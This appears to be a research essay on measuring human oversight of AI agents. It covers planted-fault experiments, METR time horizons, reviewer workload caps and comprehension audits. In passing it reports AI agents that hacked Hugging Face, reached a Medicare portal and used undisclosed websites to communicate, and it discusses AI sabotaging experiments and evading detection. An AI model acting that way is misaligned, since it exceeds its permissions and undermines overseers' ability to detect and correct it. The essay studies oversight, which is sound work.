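The AI cases do not seem to have been discovered unusually late. Hugging Face noticed the attack within five days, and OpenAI noticed the Medicare access within eight weeks. Both periods are far shorter than a software flaw typically lasts and far longer than the Knight Capital failure lasted, but neither comparison is fair. A fair comparison would match break-ins by AI agents with break-ins by people into similar systems, and measure the time from the same starting point to the same kind of discovery.

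AI agents may make some failures easier to trace. A human intruder rarely leaves a complete account of what they did and why, whereas OpenAI had records of its agents' actions. Without those records, the Medicare access might never have been discovered, because the portal's owner had not noticed it. This supports Chan and colleagues' point that agents' logs can help an auditor. But the logs helped only when someone searched them, and the search covered billions of runs.

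Every list of known failures leaves out the ones that nobody has discovered, so it understates the average time between a failure's start and its discovery. A list compiled in early October 2026 can include a failure that began in mid-June only if it was found within 16 weeks. A failure that began the same day but takes two years to find will not appear until 2028. The average delay for recent failures will therefore tend to rise as slower discoveries are added, even if supervision hasn't changed.

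The list of known incidents has already grown in this way. On 28 July, OpenAI said it had identified no other activity as serious or extensive as the attack on Hugging Face. It did not yet know about the Medicare access, which had occurred almost six weeks earlier. OpenAI's statement may still be correct, since the Medicare case was smaller. Later, six groups of outside investigators found that OpenAI's agents had used more than ten previously undisclosed websites to communicate, according to PYMNTS's *Independent Investigators Uncover Broader Rogue Activity by OpenAI Agents*. This broke the rules of the test but did not amount to hacking.

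The distortion can be large enough to make poor supervision look good. In the original example, reviewers cover 5 percent of the output each week and spot half the faults they look at. Suppose they always recognise half the kinds of fault and never recognise the rest. They will find each fault they can recognise after 20 weeks on average. The other half of the faults will never enter the company's records, so the records will show a detection lag of 20 weeks, half the 40 that the model predicted.

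## How could an experiment measure the ceiling?

Records of real failures leave out the faults that nobody has found. Experimenters can avoid this problem by planting known faults, called seeded faults, and counting how many of them reviewers miss. With enough seeded faults in systems of different complexity, they could find the ceiling, which is the level of complexity at which the share of faults that reviewers catch drops below the required standard.

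Nobody appears to have run the full experiment. The closest is *Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026), in which 36 people each oversaw a coding agent on six short programming tasks. The agent's code was correct on two tasks, failed the automatic checks on two, and had a silent fault on the other two, meaning that it passed the checks but broke a requirement or failed in an unusual case. Participants knew that passing the checks did not guarantee correct code. They fixed 28 of 71 silent faults, or 39 percent. In 34 of the 43 misses they rated their confidence at 4 or 5 out of 5, so an experiment can't use reviewers' confidence in place of an answer key.

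The share of people who fixed the fault ranged from 8 percent on one task to 75 percent on another, although every task asked for a single function, so the choice of fault evidently matters a lot. If experimenters used different faults at each level of complexity, they couldn't tell whether reviewers did worse because the system was larger or because the faults were subtler. The study also had no group working without AI and no larger systems, so it can't be used to locate a ceiling.

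### Building the experiment

A fuller experiment might use an online shop made of services, which are small programs that each do one job, such as taking payments. The experimenters build a version with 4 services, another with 8, and so on up to 512. For now, each service counts as one unit of complexity.

They then plant faults. Some should be identical in every version, so that any change in how often reviewers catch them must come from the surrounding system. For example, the payment service might charge a customer twice if the connection drops at the wrong moment. Other faults require two or more services, like the clash over the format of customer numbers. These deserve a separate curve because larger systems have room for more of them. The classification in *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* suggests others, such as an error that the system stores and reuses, a gradual drift away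 from the goal, or one error that affects several later steps.

The faults should also vary in severity, from a rounding error on an invoice to a clean-up job that deletes the backups. Severity must vary independently of subtlety. If all the catastrophic faults are the hardest to see, the experimenters can't tell whether reviewers search more carefully when more is at stake. Some versions should contain no planted fault, so the experimenters can count false alarms.

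Every team gets the same number of people and the same amount of time, for example three engineers with a day to learn the system and four hours to review it. A fault counts as caught only if the team finds it and corrects or disables it before a deadline that represents when the fault would cause harm.

Finally, the experimenters compare four conditions: people alone, AI alone, people with AI, and people with AI that is wrong. A team can discover a given fault only once, so different teams, assigned at random, review the same version under different conditions. For the wrong-AI condition, the experimenters replace the AI's report with one that overlooks the fault. *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026) used a similar method, planting errors in AI-written plans and showing all participants the same plans and drafts. A prepared report makes teams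 comparable, but it prevents them from asking the AI follow-up questions, which helped some people catch AI errors in earlier experiments.

The wrong-AI condition is worth the trouble because it explains the overall result:

share caught with help = a × R + (1 − a) × W

Here a is the share of faults that the AI reports, R is the share people catch when the AI has reported the fault, and W is the share they catch when the AI has missed it. Suppose that at some level of complexity people alone catch 50 percent of faults, R is 95 percent and W is 20 percent. With an AI that reports 80 percent of the faults, people catch 80 percent. With one that reports 40 percent, they catch 50 percent, the same as they would alone, and with one that reports 20 percent, they catch only 35 percent. An organisation could also use the formula to predict how well its reviewers would do with a new AI, as long as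 they trusted it about as much as the old one.

### Choosing a scale of complexity

Services are easy to count, but another measure might better predict what reviewers miss. The experimenters could calculate several measures for every version, fit a curve to each measure, and see which curve best predicts the results for versions they left out. This works only if the measures don't all rise together. For instance, two shops could have the same amount of code, but one could have five times as many connections between services.

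Lines of code are easy to count but a weak guide to difficulty. In 2017, Simone Scalabrino and colleagues compared 121 measures with how well programmers understood short pieces of code, and no single measure captured their understanding. But size might matter more when one system is a hundred times larger than another.

Dependency counts, which record how many parts rely on one another, come closer to measuring the interactions that worried Perrow. There seems to be little direct evidence on how well they predict the faults that people miss in whole systems. A plain count also weights a harmless dependency the same as one that can move money.

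The number of interacting agents has not consistently predicted how well people can supervise a system. In the drone experiment, pilots knew much less about their drones' status with ten drones than with five, but their knowledge hardly changed between ten and fifteen.

Expert time has a better record, although that record comes from testing AI models. In *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks*, Kwa, West and colleagues (2025) rated tasks by how long skilled people take to do them and found that models succeed less often on longer tasks. For supervision, the equivalent would be the time an unaided expert needs to find the fault. That time should predict detection well, but partly because it measures nearly the same thing, and a team can't use it to judge a system until an expert has reviewed it. Timings are also imprecise. METR (2026), the nonprofit where Kwa and colleagues did this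 work, estimates that 80 percent of individual timings fall within a factor of about 3 of a task's true length.

Air traffic researchers had a similar problem, because the number of aircraft in a sector is a poor guide to how hard the sector is to control. In the 1990s, researchers at NASA and elsewhere developed a measure called dynamic density. It combines the number of aircraft with weighted counts of things that make traffic harder to handle, such as changes of heading, speed or altitude, aircraft flying close together, and predicted conflicts. The researchers chose the weights by comparing these counts with how busy controllers were or how complex the controllers said the traffic was. The score generally predicted workload better than the number of aircraft did, although weights that fit one sector may not fit another. High workload also doesn't necessarily mean that a controller will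 miss conflicts.

Dynamic density is probably the best model for a software complexity score. It might combine the number of services, the rate of changes, and the number of recent changes that touch the same data. The experimenters would weight these factors to predict missed faults directly, which the air traffic researchers mostly did not do.

Whichever scale experimenters choose, they should measure complexity separately from volume. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* does not count a thousand one-hour maths problems as a thousand-hour task, because many people could do them in parallel.

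### Reading the ceiling off a curve

Once reviewers have tried to find the faults in every version, the experimenters can fit a curve to the share they caught. A common choice is the logistic curve, which falls from near 100 percent to near zero in an S shape:

P(caught) = 1 / (1 + e^(s × (log₂ c − log₂ c₅₀)))

Here c is the system's complexity, c₅₀ is the complexity at which people catch half the faults, and s is the slope. Taking logarithms to base 2 means that the curve counts doublings. With a slope of 1, each doubling divides the odds of catching a fault by about 2.7. With a slope of 0.5, it divides them by about 1.6. Turning the equation round gives the ceiling for any required share p:

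ceiling = c₅₀ × 2^(−ln(p / (1 − p)) / s)

In an invented example, people alone catch half the faults at 64 units, with a slope of 1. With AI, they catch half at 256 units, with a slope of 0.5. For an 80 percent standard, each ceiling is ln(0.8/0.2) divided by the slope, in doublings, below the size at which people catch half the faults. The unaided ceiling is therefore 1.39 doublings below 64 units, or 24.5 units, and the assisted ceiling is 2.77 doublings below 256 units, or 37.5 units.

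| Share of faults the team must catch | Unaided ceiling | Assisted ceiling | Assisted ÷ unaided |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 64 | 256 | 4.0 |
| 80% | 24.5 | 37.5 | 1.5 |
| 88% | 16 | 16 | 1.0 |
| 95% | 8.3 | 4.3 | 0.5 |

The same assistant quadruples the ceiling or halves it, depending on the standard, so no single ratio describes its effect. A flat assisted curve is quite plausible, because AI might help people find some faults in systems they could never have read, but trusting it might make them miss a few in small systems they would otherwise have read line by line. A team worried about catastrophic faults needs the ratio at a standard of 95 percent or higher, and the fourfold figure would badly mislead it.

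### What METR's time horizon teaches

METR already measures AI models in much the same way. A model's 50 percent time horizon is the length of task, in human working time, that the model completes half the time. METR fits a logistic curve to the results and calculates the horizon for any success rate p as

horizon = h × (1/p − 1)^(1/β)

where h is the 50 percent horizon and β is the slope. This is the same equation as the one for the ceiling, with task length in place of complexity. The horizon is a limit on the work a model can do, though, and not on how long people can leave it alone, as Zhu and Cai (2026), in *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems*, point out.

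To locate a limit, testers need some tasks that are beyond it, and METR's experience shows how quickly those can run out. In January 2026, METR enlarged its set from 170 tasks to 228, raising the number that take people eight hours or longer from 14 to 31 (METR, 2026). Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic released the next month, then solved some of the hardest. Lee (2026) reports in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* that METR's estimate for the model was 12 hours, with a confidence interval of 5 to 66 hours. In its February progress report, METR (2026) described even the enlarged set as nearly saturated, and it later labelled all measurements above 16 hours unreliable.

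METR's November update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), added more open-ended tasks and tasks that would take people far longer, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). An experiment to measure the assisted ceiling should therefore include versions of the shop well beyond what today's assisted teams can handle. If teams with AI catch most of the faults even in the 512-unit version, the experiment gives only a lower limit on the size at which they would catch half.

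Mistakes on easy tasks can also distort the estimate. A logistic curve predicts almost certain success on very easy tasks, so a few failures there flatten the whole curve. METR tested this by refitting Opus 4.6's curve as if the model had succeeded on every task shorter than 15 minutes. Although this change only improved the model's record, its 50 percent horizon fell from 12 hours to 9, while its 80 percent horizon almost doubled to more than 2 hours. METR (2026) also notes that doing better on hard tasks can lower a model's 80 percent horizon, because the curve has only two adjustable numbers and can't fit both ends separately.

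The halved ceiling in the invented example could therefore be an artefact of the fitted curve. If AI helped teams with the largest shops and made no difference in the smallest, the curve might still flatten enough to make the help look harmful at the 95 percent standard. The experimenters should check the raw counts to see whether assisted teams missed more faults in the versions with 4, 8 and 16 units. They could also fit a curve that allows for a constant rate of careless mistakes. If assisted reviewers miss 6 percent of faults however small the system is, they have no 95 percent ceiling.

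METR also tried giving all models the same slope, and this version best predicted results on tasks not used to fit it. Using that method here would assume the answer to the main question, because equal slopes would make the assisted ceiling in the example four times the unaided one at every standard.

A 50 percent success rate can also be an average over tasks with very different success rates. On tasks roughly as long as its horizon, GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on about a third, and had mixed results on the rest. If reviewers behave the same way, a second review will help only with the faults they sometimes catch. Testing several teams on each fault would show which faults those are.

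METR's results may be more dependable for how fast time horizons grow than for how long they are. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, reanalysed the data to allow for errors in the human times. A systematic error as large as the usual difference between people would move the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, but their doubling time changed by less than 10 percent in every variation. Researchers who repeated the shop experiment every year might likewise learn how fast the ceiling is rising before they knew exactly where it was. That would help show whether supervision is keeping pace with the systems, though a particular team couldn't use it to find out whether they were already over their limit.

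The shop experiment would also have to include interaction with other agents, which none of METR's original tasks involved. Witkin points out in *Against the METR graph* that Kwa and colleagues themselves list this among the differences between their tasks and real work.

### Are planted faults too easy?

People can plant only the faults they think of, and reviewers may think of the same ones. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) argues that faults made by AI could be harder to spot, because they may not resemble the mistakes human reviewers are used to and because training on human feedback pushes AI to produce work that looks correct to people. If natural faults are subtler than planted ones, the experiment will overestimate the ceiling.

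The experimenters could instead plant real mistakes that AI agents made and reviewers at first missed, by putting them back into a copy of the system. These would be more realistic, though still easier to catch than mistakes that nobody ever found.

Researchers could also record natural errors as they occur instead of planting them. *Auditable Human-Agent Teams for Autonomous X-ray Experimentation* (2026) did this for a person working with several AI agents on three experiments, noting who made each error and who caught it. The lead agent made 45 to 61 percent of the errors and caught 41 to 48 percent, including many of its own. The person caught 12 percent of the other agents' errors in each of the first two experiments and 26 percent in the last. Agents often diagnosed problems from code and logs, while the person checked whether results made physical sense. Such a record shows how people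 and agents divide the work of finding errors, but it can't give a true miss rate because it includes only known errors.

Combining planted faults with natural faults discovered later might work better. Suppose reviewers catch 90 percent of the planted faults in a system, and months of use then expose 20 natural faults that were there during the review. If the reviewers caught only 12 of those 20, the planted faults were probably too easy, and the experimenters should lower their estimate of the ceiling.

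### Reviewers who know they are being tested

Reviewers may also search harder in an experiment than at work. A similar problem arises at some airport checkpoints, where software inserts pictures of weapons into X-ray images of real bags, then tells the screener whether they caught the fake. This changes the performance it is meant to measure, because screeners see threats far more often than they otherwise would.

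People miss a larger share of targets when targets are rare. In a 2005 laboratory experiment by Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues, volunteers looked for tools in cluttered pictures. They missed 7 percent of the tools when half the pictures contained one, but 30 percent when only one picture in a hundred did. Professional screeners have more training than these volunteers, but a test with frequent fake threats could still overestimate the share of real threats they catch, because real threats almost never appear.

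Dissanayake and colleagues' results suggest that feedback also matters. Participants fixed 28 percent of the silent faults in the first round and 51 percent in the second, after the researchers showed them how their earlier solutions had performed. Practice could explain some of the gain. Participants fixed 12 of 24 silent faults that came straight after a visible failure, but only 1 of 11 when a task with correct code came in between. A visible failure may therefore make people careful for just one task. The evidence for this is weak, because the 11 cases came from six people, and over the whole study participants did no better on silent faults after a visible failure than before one.

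To measure how people supervise on an ordinary day, the experimenters would have to make faults rare, hold back the results until the end, and keep reviewers working long enough for their attention to settle to its usual level. These conditions make the experiment more expensive.

### Faults that no expert could find

In the sandwiching design, Bowman and colleagues treat the experts' evaluation as an upper bound on the quality of supervision, so the method can't test supervision of work that no expert can evaluate.

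Planting faults partly avoids this limit, because whoever planted a fault knows where it is even if no expert could find it. For example, someone could change one constant in the code that encrypts customers' card numbers, and an expert might study that code for a month without noticing. But if a reviewer with AI reports a different fault in the same code, and no expert can tell whether it is real, the experimenters won't know whether to count it as a discovery or a false alarm. The experiment would also measure only how well reviewers find the kinds of fault that someone can invent.

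AI might eventually invent harder tasks for such an experiment, but so far it seems to be poor at similar work. METR asked models to design new tests of AI for its researchers, and its staff considered none of the tests useful, according to Newsroom America.

Experimenters could also run the study with people of different skill levels to see how the ceiling changes. In Dissanayake and colleagues' study, beginners fixed 17 percent of the silent faults, intermediate programmers 39 percent and advanced programmers 57 percent. If AI helped beginners supervise systems that otherwise only experts could, it might also help experts supervise systems too complex for them to handle alone. This extrapolation could fail if the AI's mistakes on those more complex systems are ones no person can recognise.

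### How many faults are enough?

Measuring a ceiling takes a lot of data, even for an ordinary standard such as catching 80 percent of faults. Suppose the experimenters in the invented example already know the slopes of both curves and test 100 independent faults in each condition, all at about the complexity where people catch 80 percent. They could then locate the unaided ceiling to within a factor of about 1.4. The assisted ceiling would be uncertain by a factor of about 2, because the assisted curve is flatter and a small error in the catch rate therefore produces a large error in complexity. The true ratio between the two ceilings is 1.5, but the estimate could fall anywhere from about 0.7 to 3.3. They would need about 320 faults in each condition for the typical confidence interval to exclude a ratio of 1.

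Very high standards are even harder to verify. If reviewers miss 1 percent of faults, the chance that they catch all of n independent faults is 0.99ⁿ. This falls below 5 percent at n = 299, so showing with 95 percent confidence that the miss rate is below 1 percent takes about 300 faults with none missed. If the reviewers miss one, the test requires 473 faults in total, and if they miss two, 628. Even a team whose true miss rate is 0.5 percent has only a 22 percent chance of catching all 299 faults.

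These numbers assume that each fault is an independent test. If each reviewer handles ten faults, and results from the same reviewer have a correlation of 0.2, then 299 faults provide only as much information as about 107 independent ones. The answer key also has to be nearly perfect. If 2 percent of the planted faults turn out to be harmless because of some other part of the code, a flawless team will appear to miss 2 percent. METR gives similar reasons for not reporting a 99 percent time horizon. Measuring one would take many more tasks, and the result would be more sensitive to broken tasks.

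Making the faults realistically rare multiplies the work. If one change in a hundred contains a fault, reviewers have to read 29,900 changes to encounter 299 faults. At ten minutes per change, one version of the shop under one condition would take about 5,000 hours to review. Eight versions under the three conditions that involve people would take about 120,000 hours, or 60 people working full time for a year. The experimenters could avoid most of this work by testing only the versions closest to the expected ceiling, but the AI they tested would probably be out of date by the time they finished.

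## What can an organisation measure while its systems are running?

A company's staff already review real work every day, and the company can record how those reviews go. Such records are useful because an experiment that takes 60 people a year can't show whether the company is supervising this month's changes well enough. Chan and colleagues propose 14 measures for companies that use AI in their own AI research, and several would also suit other organisations that run AI agents.

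### Counting the faults that got through

The oversight effectiveness retrospective, as Chan and colleagues call it, comes closest to measuring the oversight gap. The company takes a random sample of AI-generated work, such as code changes or analyses of experiments. For each item it records what kind of human review took place, how much AI helped the reviewer, which defects have been found, and whether each was found during review, between review and release, or after release. It then reports the share of items with defects and the time to discovery for each level of severity.

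Unless an organisation separates faults by severity, quick discovery of minor faults can hide slow discovery of serious ones. If engineers find 95 trivial bugs within a day and five serious ones after 60 days, the average time to discovery is under four days.

If people review as carefully as before and the defect rate rises, oversight demand has probably grown. Comparing reviewed with unreviewed work is more likely to mislead, because teams tend to send their hardest changes to review. Suppose 10 percent of difficult changes contain a fault and review catches 60 percent of these, so 4 percent of difficult changes go out with a fault. If 2 percent of easy changes contain a fault and nobody reviews them, the reviewed code looks twice as bad as the unreviewed code. An organisation could avoid this problem by choosing at random which of several similar changes get a closer review. It would still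 count only the defects that somebody finds, and Chan and colleagues warn that existing checks may be better at finding human errors than AI ones.

Time tracking takes less effort than retrospectives, which take the most of any oversight measure. Software could sort what researchers do on their screens into categories such as writing code, running experiments and reviewing AI output, which would show how much oversight people perform. But hours are a poor guide to attention. Ten minutes of review by an expert may be more useful than an hour by a newcomer, and the software can't detect whether someone with a change open on the screen is reading it.

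Whenever staff sign off a major decision, such as starting a large training run or releasing a model, a company could also survey them on whether AI proposed the options, supplied the analysis or made a recommendation that people adopted with little change. More AI involvement suggests a greater need for oversight, because a mistake by the AI would do more harm. The answers are subjective, though, and staff may play down the AI's part to protect their reputations.

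Chan and colleagues also want companies to count incidents in which an AI system tries to subvert their work, for example by sabotaging an experiment or hiding misbehaviour. A rising count may mean that demand for oversight is growing, or only that detection has improved. If agents keep making 50 attempts a year while the detection rate rises from 20 to 40 percent, the count doubles from 10 to 20. A low count is also hard to interpret, because a system that subverts the work may also evade detection. Some apparent sabotage results from a misunderstood instruction.

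Permission lists are easier to compile. They list the actions AI systems may take, such as changing live code or starting a training run, and the human approval each requires. Demand may be higher where agents can take significant actions without review, unless the agents are much more reliable than people. Practice may differ from the written rules if managers grant exceptions freely or approve requests without reading them.

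These measures are more useful together. If AI plays a growing part in major decisions while defects in its work are rising, the company has more reason to worry than if only one of these were happening. None of these measures directly tests how much people could catch, so Chan and colleagues also recommend planting problems to see whether the company's live oversight detects them.

Most of the measures describe automation that has already happened, and outsiders may find it hard to check numbers a company collects about itself. Bodkin and colleagues add that a company can't determine from the measures when to stop. It might learn that its defect rate has risen from 3 to 5 percent and still not know whether 5 percent is too high.

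### A limit on each reviewer's workload

An organisation can turn measurements into a rule by capping how much each person reviews. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems*, which the Gradient Institute prepared for the Australian government in August 2026, recommends setting a maximum load per reviewer for each level of risk. The organisation then tracks signs of strain, including how long requests wait, how long reviewers spend on each, how often they override the agents and how many planted errors they catch. If the load exceeds the limit, the organisation must slow the work, pause low-priority agents or add reviewers.

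Suppose four reviewers each spend four hours a day on high-risk actions by a company's agents. A careful review takes 20 minutes, so the limit is 12 actions per reviewer per day. The company's records might look like this:

| | Limit | March | June |
|---|---|---|---|
| Actions per reviewer per day | At most 12 | 11 | 18 |
| Average time per review | At least 20 minutes | 22 minutes | 13 minutes |
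| Longest wait in the queue | At most 4 hours | 2 hours | 3 hours |
| Actions that reviewers override | None set | 8% | 4% |
| Planted faults caught | At least 85% | 27 of 30 | 19 of 30 |

The queue is still within its limit in June, but only because reviewers have sped up. They now catch 63 percent of the planted faults, down from 90 percent in March, which suggests that overrides fell because reviewers are missing more faults rather than because the agents have improved. With only 30 planted faults, the true June rate could be anywhere from about 44 to 80 percent, and even 80 percent is below the standard. The March rate could be anywhere from 73 to 98 percent, so the team may not have met the standard then either.

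*Queue & AI* (2026) models why reviewers speed up. A reviewer weighs the time it takes to check an AI draft against the expected loss from missing an error. As the queue grows, each minute spent on one draft delays more of the others, so the reviewer skips more drafts and checks the rest less thoroughly. This may be a reasonable response to a long queue, so telling reviewers to be more careful is unlikely to fix it, but limiting their load removes the pressure to rush.

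In June, the team receives 72 actions a day and can properly review 48. It could add two reviewers or pause the agents responsible for the other 24 actions. It could also make the agents wait for review, but the backlog would grow by 24 actions a day and reach 240, or five days' work, after ten working days. Waiting therefore only works for a temporary surge. Automated rules could also handle some of the actions if these prove low-risk and easy to reverse.

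If the number of actions keeps growing, a fixed team has to turn away a growing share of them. *Flow-by-Flow* (2026) derives this for an institution that reviews submissions. When capacity is fixed and demand grows steadily, the backlog stays bounded only if the share of submissions the institution admits falls towards zero. The team in the example can admit 67 percent of its agents' actions in June. If the number of actions grows by 10 percent a month, the team can admit only 21 percent a year later, and it would need 19 reviewers to handle them all.

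AI assistance can raise the limit. If a new tool cuts a careful review to 10 minutes and the four reviewers still catch 85 percent of the planted faults, they can handle 96 actions a day. At the same growth rate, the agents would use up the extra capacity in about three months.

An organisation that measures only its average workload can miss periods when its staff are overloaded. *When Can Fraud Operations Authorize Automation?* (2026) calculated how much work an automated fraud-detection system would leave for people. The average was similar in two of its datasets, at 46 and 43 percent of incoming events, but the workload exceeded 50 percent in 41 percent of periods with the first dataset and only 11 percent with the second. A team with enough people to review half of all events would look adequately staffed on average in both cases, but would be short of reviewers much more often in the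 first.

This kind of limit measures volume, so by itself it can't show how complex a system reviewers can safely supervise. To estimate that, the team could group the planted faults by how many services each change touches. If reviewers catch 95 percent of the faults in changes to one service, 88 percent in changes to three and 60 percent in changes to six, the complexity limit for an 85 percent standard is between three and six services. This comparison would need many more than 30 faults. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* also suggests giving reviewers a finished piece of work by several agents and asking them to reconstruct what happened, why, and where someone could have intervened.

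### Is there a minimum level of understanding?

A reviewer can stay within a workload limit and still not understand the work. *Position* (Lin, Ge and colleagues, 2026) proposes a Cognitive Integrity Threshold, the minimum understanding a person must keep to oversee AI-assisted work meaningfully. A person below this threshold still approves work but can no longer govern the system.

The threshold depends on the person's role, and people can meet it without being able to do the whole job by hand. Programmers, for example, must be able to reason about how the program can fail, what its design is for and which conditions must always hold, but they don't have to memorise syntax. Doctors may use AI for diagnosis, but they must be able to list possible illnesses, spot contradictions and recognise when to escalate a case. Lin and colleagues group these abilities into verifying a result, reconstructing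 how it came about and knowing where the system stops being reliable.

They expect oversight to collapse at the threshold instead of declining in step with understanding. On a normal day the AI makes up for what people don't know, so tests pass and decisions look sound. When something unusual happens, people have to work out which assumption failed, and by then they may not be able to. Like Bainbridge, they don't expect more reliable automation to remove this risk. The World Economic Forum's *The oversight paradox* (2026) similarly argues that oversight "quietly depreciates, task by task" as AI takes on more of the work.

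Nobody appears to have located the threshold. Lin and colleagues illustrate it with a curve that has no units, and they argue that the collapse would be sudden but don't measure it. A sudden failure doesn't prove that there is a sharp threshold, because people's understanding might decline smoothly for two years without anyone noticing if nothing tests it until the first serious anomaly.

Researchers could look for a threshold by measuring how well different people understand a system, then giving each of them the same unfamiliar failure to fix without AI. If the share who fix it drops from 80 to 20 percent over a narrow range of understanding, the threshold is real and an organisation should keep people's understanding well above it. If the share falls gradually, the organisation has to decide how much understanding is enough, just as it has to choose a required catch rate before it can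 define a ceiling.

### Comprehension audits

Bodkin and colleagues credit Lin and colleagues with the idea of setting a minimum and checking it without AI, but say Lin's group doesn't explain how an AI company should apply it. A comprehension audit is meant to be a way to apply it. Independent auditors examine whether the people responsible for a piece of research understand it, and the work stops if they don't.

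The auditors first choose a contribution. A contribution is any piece of work that changes the company's products or beliefs, such as an experiment and its conclusions or a change to how the company trains a model. It may include hundreds of code changes or agent runs. Whoever directed the work and accepted the results is responsible for all of it, however much AI did. Auditors can choose a contribution because it is important or new, or because few people seem to have looked at it, based on the records. They also pick some at random so that they can see trends in the results.

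The contributors get too little notice to cram. In a meeting of perhaps 90 minutes, similar to the oral defence of a thesis, auditors ask what the contribution does, why the team designed it that way and how it fails. Contributors may use AI to find and display their work but not to analyse it or produce answers. They must also say if they learned something only after finishing the work. The depth of understanding they need depends on the subject:

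| Required understanding | Subjects |
|---|---|
| Deep | Architecture and design, how the software behaves, the process behind decisions |
| Good familiarity | Key findings, analysis of results |
| No more than the industry has | The AI model's internals, root causes of its behaviour |

No one has to know everything, but at least one contributor must be able to answer questions about each important aspect. This could miss a fault that arises between two people's areas, such as the clash over the format of customer numbers. But the auditors also ask how the components work together, so they might find such gaps.

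A team can pass, pass with conditions or fail, and one critical gap in knowledge is enough to fail. The company must then pause development of the contribution, and any release that depends on it, until the contributors show they understand the contribution. After repeated failures, the unit responsible loses its authority to release anything and must withdraw affected releases. A team can appeal, but the restrictions stay in force during the appeal. Individuals face no discipline, because people who fear punishment have more reason to bluff.

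The audit tests understanding, not the quality of the work. In one of the paper's fictional examples, a team takes a shortcut to meet a deadline and still passes, because the team understands what it left out.

If a share f of contributions would fail, the chance that n random audits find at least one failure is

1 − (1 − f)ⁿ

If a quarter of contributions would fail an audit, 17 audits have a 99 percent chance of finding at least one failure. If only 5 percent would fail, that chance drops to 58 percent, and the company would need 90 audits to reach 99 percent. Finding one failure in 17 audits also gives little information about how common failures are, because that result is compatible with a true rate anywhere from well under 1 percent to about 29 percent.

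Nobody has tried these audits yet. Bodkin and colleagues propose a pilot of 22 audits over about three months, which they estimate would take 1,000 hours of auditors' time and 150 hours of staff time. They concede that if every team passed, the pilot couldn't show whether the staff understood their work or the test was too easy. Auditing a few people on code they had no part in writing could help settle this, because if they passed too, the test would be too easy.

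Auditors who depend on an AI company for income or access may hesitate to fail its teams, so Bodkin and colleagues would prefer mandatory audits by a firm the company doesn't choose. A more basic uncertainty is whether people who pass catch more faults. A company could test this by comparing audit grades with the defects later found in each contribution.

### Understanding or results?

Bodkin and colleagues hold that approving AI-written work without understanding it is meaningless. Gaube and colleagues judge oversight by its results instead. In their definition, oversight is effective if it makes harm less likely and less severe, and people may share the task across an organisation and use technology to do it. They still require the people who intervene to understand enough to recognise when they should. Taken to their extremes, the two positions would lead to different rules:

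| Situation | Rule 1: responsible people must understand the work unaided | Rule 2: people and tools together must catch 90% of serious faults |
|---|---|---|
| The team can explain its work but catches 60% of planted faults | Go ahead | Stop |
| The team can't explain its work but catches 95% with AI help | Stop | Go ahead |
| The team can't explain its work, and nobody can plant realistic faults | Stop | No basis for a decision |

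The first rule would probably stop much of the work done by the OpenAI team that left almost all review to its agents, but the second might allow it if the agents and engineers together caught enough planted faults.

The first rule allows contributors to use AI to learn about a system before an audit, as long as they can explain it without AI afterwards. It also allows them to divide the subjects among themselves. A team under this rule could therefore supervise more than its unaided ceiling suggests, but it would give up any part of the assisted ceiling that depends on AI catching faults in work that nobody on the team can explain.

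The strongest reason to accept that loss is that the tools may fail, as Hugging Face found when commercial AI models refused to help with its investigation. Gaube and colleagues say oversight may have to achieve handover, where people take over when the AI fails, and people need some ability to work without the AI to do that. People who understand a system may also recognise a fault that nobody thought to plant.

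But someone who understands a program can still miss its faults. Even the advanced programmers in Dissanayake and colleagues' experiment missed many of the silent faults. A company that relied on audits alone could have engineers who explain its systems well but miss many of their faults.

The better rule probably depends on how much damage a fault can do. Where faults show up quickly and engineers can reverse them, results are good evidence, and insisting that someone understand every detail would take a lot of work for little extra safety. Where one fault could do permanent harm, a company would struggle to plant enough faults to verify the catch rate it needs. In that case, it makes sense to require both understanding and good results, and to test the team with its AI switched off or giving wrong answers.

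### What AI companies publish

Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* uses the company's internal data to show how AI is speeding up its research. The company's figure for the share of work that Claude "led" comes from a wider automation index. In August 2026, more than 90 percent of the work was rated "AI collaborates" or higher on that index, according to Bodkin and colleagues. OpenAI reports how often its agents complete tasks and how often people have to intervene, broken down by expected task length.

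The index measures how the company divides its work, so it is at best a rough guide to oversight demand. A reader commenting on a Redwood Research post objects that the share of work done by AI does not reflect how AI changes what work a company does. Suppose researchers do 100 hours of work a week and agents add the equivalent of 400 hours of experiments that nobody would otherwise have run. The AI's share is 80 percent, although it has replaced none of the researchers' work. If people need to check those experiments, oversight demand has still gone up.

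Intervention rates come closest to measuring supervision, but a rate can fall because agents make fewer faults or because people notice fewer of them. Suppose agents complete 100 tasks, 20 of which contain a serious fault, and people notice and correct 16. A year later, the published rate is only 8 interventions per 100 tasks. If 10 of those tasks contain a serious fault, people still notice 80 percent of the faults and miss 2. If 20 do, people notice only 40 percent and miss 12.

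None of these figures measures how well staff understand the agents' work. Bodkin and colleagues find that neither company says what level of any measure would make it slow down. Both are certified under ISO 42001, an international standard for managing AI, but the standard covers management processes, not staff understanding. Both have also promised independent evaluators the same kind of access as employees, but neither has committed to testing people's understanding.

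Such tests may become more important as people watch less of the work. In July 2026, Boris Cherny, who created Anthropic's coding agent Claude Code, said the company was on the third of his "Steps of AI Adoption" and pushing toward the fourth. At the third step, people manage agents by stepping in only when something seems wrong. At the fourth, hundreds or thousands of agents run at once, and Claude starts most of them.

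Outsiders also disagree about how to read the productivity figures. Anthropic estimated that overall progress would double only if AI raised its staff's productivity by about ten times as much as it had observed. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* is very sceptical of this estimate, and guesses that progress would double if AI made staff work about five times as fast. If that guess is more accurate, the amount of work that needs oversight could grow much sooner than Anthropic's estimate implies.

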